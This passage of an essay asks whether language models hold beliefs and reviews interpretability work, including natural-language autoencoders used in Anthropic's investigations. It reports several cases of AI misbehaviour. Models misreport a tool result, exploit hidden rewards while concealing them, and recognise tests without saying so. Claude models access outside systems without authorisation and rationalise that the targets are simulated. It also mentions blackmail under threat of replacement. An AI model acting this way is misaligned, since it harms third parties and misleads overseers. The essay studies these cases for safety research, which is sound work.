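Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether language models have beliefs and desires into two parts. They argue that models have robust internal representations, because they satisfy conditions from several philosophical theories. Some of their evidence concerns credence, or degree of belief. Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from a hidden process with several possible states. A perfect predictor of such a sequence keeps a probability for each state and updates it after every token. If $\eta$ is the row of current probabilities,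 and $T^{(x)}$ contains the chances of moving between states while producing token $x$, the new row is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers found these probabilities laid out in the transformers' activations, in the geometric pattern the theory predicts. The activations also encoded information about the more distant future that was not needed for the next token. This is closer to a belief than an active concept is, since it includes a degree of confidence that changes with the evidence. But it comes from small artificial processes, and the transformers did nothing with the information except predict tokens.

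Goldstein and Levinstein also consider whether models have stable dispositions to act, and find the evidence suggestive but not decisive. In one study, GPT-3 offered more generous splits in a bargaining game after playing the recipient. Coding agents now pursue a user's objective through many steps, revising their plans when a test fails. However, the objective comes from the user, agents typically start each session without memory of the last, and several layers of training and instructions may conflict.

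Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat, because a slight change in the prompt can make a model behave very differently. They reply that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals, or that the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it does not believe. Behaviour alone could hardly refute either reply, since almost any inconsistency would fit one of them. Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about theories on which beliefs are internal states with the right role, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals and only limited evidence from its behaviour.

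Friedman and Duede draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that researchers who match internal states against a list of features of belief cannot rule out similar attitudes, such as acceptance, which Bratman distinguished from belief. For example, a forager choosing supper may treat a doubtful mushroom as poisonous without believing that it is. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief stays the same across contexts and responds to evidence. Either kind of state could influence output, occur across subjects and be fairly coherent, so they argue that current probes are too coarse to distinguish the two. The way to tell them apart is to observe behaviour in many settings that vary the stakes and the evidence.

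Friedman and Duede draw on a 2017 neuroscience paper by John Krakauer and colleagues. Nobody could work out from an ostrich feather that birds fly. In research on weakly electric fish, scientists tried the narrow signals that prey produce only after watching the fish hunt, and these signals led them to a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's environment, where researchers can vary the prompts, the available tools, the earlier exchanges and the model's training. They recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

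By that standard, high accuracy on a list of ordinary true and false statements is a weak test for belief, because a state that tracked expert opinion would also pass. The criticism seems right about most truth probes so far. It does not show that probes must be coarse, since researchers can apply a probe in every setting Friedman and Duede want to vary.

Friedman and Duede give the example of a 2025 behavioural study in which Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for their views, for instance on banning single-use plastics, and recorded related choices, such as which utensils they picked. Both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models had debated the issue or read about it. Friedman and Duede say that anyone can use this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs, and they are right if the aim is to predict how a long conversation will affect a model. But the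 models may have changed their minds or gone along with what they had read, and the result is consistent with either. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether the original views will return in a new setting.

Behavioural tests are also weaker evidence when a system can recognise them, as the finished Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail scenario. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that such tests must allow for strategic behaviour. A model that warns against death caps only when it detects an evaluation could pass many varied tests if they all looked like evaluations.

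Researchers could combine the two approaches by testing the mushroom model on a species whose toxicity is uncertain. They would first use ordinary questions to find an internal state that seems to mark the species as poisonous. Then they would change the stakes but not the evidence, asking about the species once for a quiz and once for a child's supper. If the state is a belief, it should be about equally active both times, although the advice may be more cautious for the supper. A state of acceptance should be more active for the supper. Next they would keep the stakes the same and add a laboratory report that found no toxin. A belief should then weaken, even if the user insists on a warning and the model gives one.

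Finally, they would weaken the state and check whether the answers to the cook, the novelist and the quiz all change as they should, since a reading might behave like a belief without affecting the answers. No published experiment described here has applied all of these tests to a single state.

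## Evidence from investigations of deployed models

When a deployed or soon-to-be-deployed model does something alarming, its developers need to explain that particular act, but they often don't know which internal state to test. In 2026, investigators at Anthropic began using a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. This makes it easy to form explanations based on what the activations represent, but harder to know whether those explanations are true.

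### From an activation to a paragraph and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, but they rewrite an activation as a paragraph of text instead of a sum of components. The tool consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. It works as follows:

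1. The researchers run the model under study on a text and record its activations $h$ for one token at one layer.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives $h$ in place of one word of a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. It does not see the original text.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and produces a new list of numbers, $\hat{h}(z)$.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared difference between the two lists:

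$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|_2^2$$

The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: descriptions that led to a smaller error become more likely.

An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never received activations as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each piece. Opus 4.5 saw the text but not the activations, so its summaries were guesses. These summaries sounded like reports of thoughts, which is partly why the finished tool's descriptions can sound that way too.

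The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first stage of training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### False text that rebuilds well

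Suppose the verbaliser wrote "chanterelle" whenever the model read about a death cap, and "death cap" whenever it read about a chanterelle. If the reconstructor had learned to reverse the swap, it could rebuild the activations perfectly from descriptions that were always wrong. False details can also help reconstruction in less contrived cases. On a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source that did not appear in the text. The title could still have helped the reconstructor produce activations suited to Korean history.

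Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so the information is mostly in the descriptions' meaning rather than their exact wording. This test would miss the swapped mushrooms, because the French names would be swapped too. The researchers also used five tasks in which they knew what the activations should encode, which could catch such a swap. Performance improved during training, though on one classification task the score of the tool for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 per cent.

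To look for invented detail, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract every checkable claim about the input text and judge whether it was true. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Claims about the theme of a passage were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the passage. Deleting a single true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. The researchers also compared descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true.

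Readers can check a description's claims about the input against the input itself, but they have no similar check for a claim such as "the model suspects that the user is lying". Like an activation oracle, the verbaliser might also add inferences that the model under study never made. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises reading the descriptions for themes and looking for independent support before fully trusting them.

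### Three puzzles about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the tool when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The tool's descriptions of tokens before "vodka" already referred to Russian, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed the word to "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply began and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

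The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the investigators to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language. In Dretske's terms, the faulty data was a structuring cause, which explains why slight cues could lead to Russian replies at all.

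It is less certain whether the state represented the user as a Russian speaker or only prepared the model to write Russian. The descriptions would mention Russian in both cases, and the training data could have produced either state. Researchers could test this by weakening the state and asking the model, in English, to guess where the user grew up. The guess should change if the state represents the user, but not if it only prepares the language of the reply.

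In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to calculate a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 beforehand and went back to that answer. An attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the question and outweighed a feature for 92 on the tool's output. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the misreported answer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. The graph shows where 491 came from, but not whether the model noticed that it was misreporting the tool's output.

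The third puzzle comes closest to establishing claim 4, that content explains the output. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description of the activations at the end of the formula and changed "rewarded" to "penalised". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activations at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. As with the swap of "spider" and "ant", the edit concerned something the answer never mentions.

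The edit might have made the model represent even numbers as penalised, or it might have made it more obedient to the user. Researchers could test which by having the user ask for an even number while leaving the formula unchanged. After the edit, a model that represents even numbers as penalised should tend to give an odd number despite the request, while a more obedient model should give an even one. The original effect was also fragile, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that small details of the prompt changed the model's behaviour and that the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

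### Unspoken suspicion of a test

In a version of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer who planned to replace it. Its written reasoning contained no mention of a possible test, but one description of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether such descriptions track a real suspicion. For each conversation, they generated descriptions for 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the conversation as "aware" if a grading model found awareness of a test in any of them. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97 per cent. They then made three comparisons in which suspicion ought to differ:

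- **Tests and ordinary use.** The measure exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. It was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16 per cent on a test for destructive acts while coding, against less than 1 per cent in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.
- **Steering.** The researchers compared activations under a prompt saying that the model was undergoing testing with activations under a matched prompt, and used the difference as a direction. On all six tests they tried, adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it.
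- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on every test, though several of the differences could be noise.

The absolute figures are hard to interpret because a single description out of 50 is enough. If each description has an independent probability $q$ of being graded as aware, the probability for the conversation is

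$$1 - (1-q)^{50}.$$

A $q$ of only 0.6 per cent would produce the SWE-bench figure of 26 per cent, so that figure does not mean that the model believed it was being tested on a quarter of the problems. The comparison with ordinary use is more informative, because a rate below 1 per cent there implies that $q$ was below about 0.02 per cent. The measure can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test it was lower than the rate at which the model voiced suspicion, and even descriptions of tokens next to a voiced suspicion contained no sign of it.

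It is also unclear what the measure tracks. One description that counted as aware read "Consistent with swebench task format". A model can recognise a test's format without believing that it is being tested, as a teacher can recognise an exam question in a pupil's homework. Making the prompts more realistic changed their format as well as the likelihood that they were tests. The steering result is partly automatic, because the researchers added the direction to the activations that the verbaliser then described. A better comparison would use exam questions that real students paste in when asking for help. If the measure stayed high, it would be tracking the format.

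The three comparisons support claim 2 for something close to "this is a test". None of them tested whether suspicion kept the model from blackmailing anyone. To test claim 4, researchers would have to weaken the suspicion and see whether blackmail became more common.

*Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* compares this autoencoder with two other ways of putting a model's states into words, again using awareness of being tested as the case. Asking the model about itself sometimes failed because the model did not recognise the situation. A method that answers questions about activations could respond to the wrong source of those activations, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes contained no relevant clue. These failures are a reason not to treat any of the three methods as ground truth.

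### A motive that the researchers had planted

Investigators of a real incident can't check their explanation against a known answer, so Anthropic also tested the tool on a model whose hidden motive it had created. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes and avoided advising people to see a doctor. An AI investigator succeeded if it discovered the single reason behind these habits.

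Without access to the training data, investigators with the natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, and those without it in less than 3 per cent, according to Anthropic. A sparse autoencoder did not help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none that connected chocolate with doctors. In the natural language descriptions, the model's habits sometimes appeared as "known reward model biases", a content-level generalisation that covers both the chocolate habit and the doctor habit.

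The verbaliser began as a copy of the trained model, so it had also learned about the invented study. It might have detected only chocolate in the activations and filled in the rest from its training. However, a verbaliser for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, although it should have retained the same information about the study. The mention of reward models therefore seems to depend on something in the earlier layer. The benchmark did not test whether that state caused the model to add chocolate.

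### Reasons for unauthorised actions

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first said that the models seemed to have believed the targets were part of a simulation, as they often wrote in their reasoning. In September, it withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment. Anthropic now thought the reasoning was biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

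Claude Mythos 5 was the most serious case. In about 1 per cent of its actions, its reasoning clearly treated what it found as a sign of the real internet. When researchers showed the same findings one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies classified 79 per cent of them as coming from real systems. The model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task.

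The investigators looked for signs that Mythos 5 represented the systems as real while writing that they were simulated. For 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning referred to a simulation, autoencoder descriptions indicated that something was real. A second tool measured how closely the activations resembled those that usually precede a given word. It registered words of doubt such as "perhaps" on 11.6 per cent of tokens in sentences about the simulation and 8.2 per cent in a comparison set. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

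That caution seems right. In one of the 44 cases, the model wrote about a simulated payment page, but according to the description a real one had loaded. "Real" could mean that the page was not an error message, which would not contradict the model's belief that the page was simulated. The investigators also found descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" in 103 of 2,430 answers to later questions. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may only summarise the text.

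A similar incident involved an unreleased research model. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it answered no 225 times out of 300, but in 210 of those cases it continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The investigators found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of those 210 answers and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If the comparison group was the other 15 answers, finding none means little, because the same rate would predict fewer than one case among them.

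Researchers got firmer evidence by rerunning Mythos 5 from points within the original transcripts. When they added signs that the system was real before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which its reasoning allowed for this possibility rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still went ahead about 45 per cent of the time. When a line stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. Certainty that the target was real stopped the model, so the simulation mattered to that extent. But the original explanation also implies that serious doubt about the simulation should have made the model more cautious, and it did not.

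Anthropic explains Claude Opus 4.7's actions differently, concluding that they appeared to depend on a belief that it had authorisation. In 89 per cent of answers the model said that its target was a real company, and in 75 per cent it said that it had authorisation. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of runs in which it interacted with the system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a stronger message from the user reduced it to zero.

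The model may instead have represented nothing about permission until someone raised the subject. In only 1.5 per cent of reruns did its reasoning include questions about who owned the system or whether it had authorisation. A prohibition would stop the model whether it believed it had permission or had never considered the matter. Asking the model whether it had permission does not show which was true, because the question may prompt it to form a view. Investigators would need to find an internal state that represented permission before anyone asked, then weaken it and see whether the model hesitated.

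Anthropic trusted the models' written reasoning and answers more than reruns or readings of activations, because its researchers have more experience interpreting written output. It also reports that the researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### A change of aim at two laboratories

These investigations went ahead without a complete account of any model's circuits, and two leading laboratories no longer make such an account their main goal. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". They recommend choosing a task that stands in for a real safety problem, trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's reasoning, and developing more complex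 methods only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on models' awareness of being tested, where simple steering did better than more complex methods.

Disappointing results prompted the change. Astral Codex Ten reports that attempts to use feature maps for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler techniques. In his introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, Wiblin writes that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda says he wants to use interpretability for "model biology" on worrying behaviour and to establish whether people should be concerned.

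Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now prioritizes work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Another is that the number of incidents is growing, and investigating them often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" (Lindsey's quotation marks).

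Neither laboratory has conceded that the explanatory gap cannot be closed, but DeepMind's approach often makes closing it unnecessary. If subtracting a direction reliably stops a model from treating tests differently from real use, the method is useful whether the direction represents "this is a test" or "this looks like an exam". Claim 3 is enough here, as it was for Ronge and colleagues when they compared steering with medicine.

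Anthropic's investigators can't set claim 4 aside as easily, because they have to say why a model acted. They can also describe a model at a higher level without conceding the gap. Pylyshyn's prediction about the emergency call didn't require an account of the caller's nerves, and researchers with a complete wiring diagram would still have to establish what its parts represent. But without full decomposition, investigators can't check a content description by tracing the state's effects through to the output. They have to rely more on whether the description predicts what the model will do in new cases, and so far they treat their descriptions as hypotheses for such tests, not as sufficient explanations.

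### What one incident can add to many trials

Case reports like the one on the Russian replies can reveal possibilities that experiments would miss, because researchers designing an experiment must decide in advance which contents to test. Hardly anyone would have thought to test whether Opus 4.6 represented English speakers as Russian. The investigators learned of this possibility from an actual failure, which they then traced to the training data.

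Incidents can also include mistakes that are hard to stage. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, in which the model took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. In every one of those runs, its reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, so the simulation can show how the model acts when it correctly represents its surroundings as simulated. Only the real incident could show the model mistaking the real internet for a simulation, and such an error is one sign that a state represents something.

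A single transcript, however, can't show how much something the model represented affected what it did. The unreleased research model eventually recognised the name of a real company, wrote that the company was outside the exercise and stopped. When researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. It never stopped when they replaced the real company with an invented one, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. Seeing the real name did make a difference, but someone who had read only the original transcript would have expected the model to stop every time.
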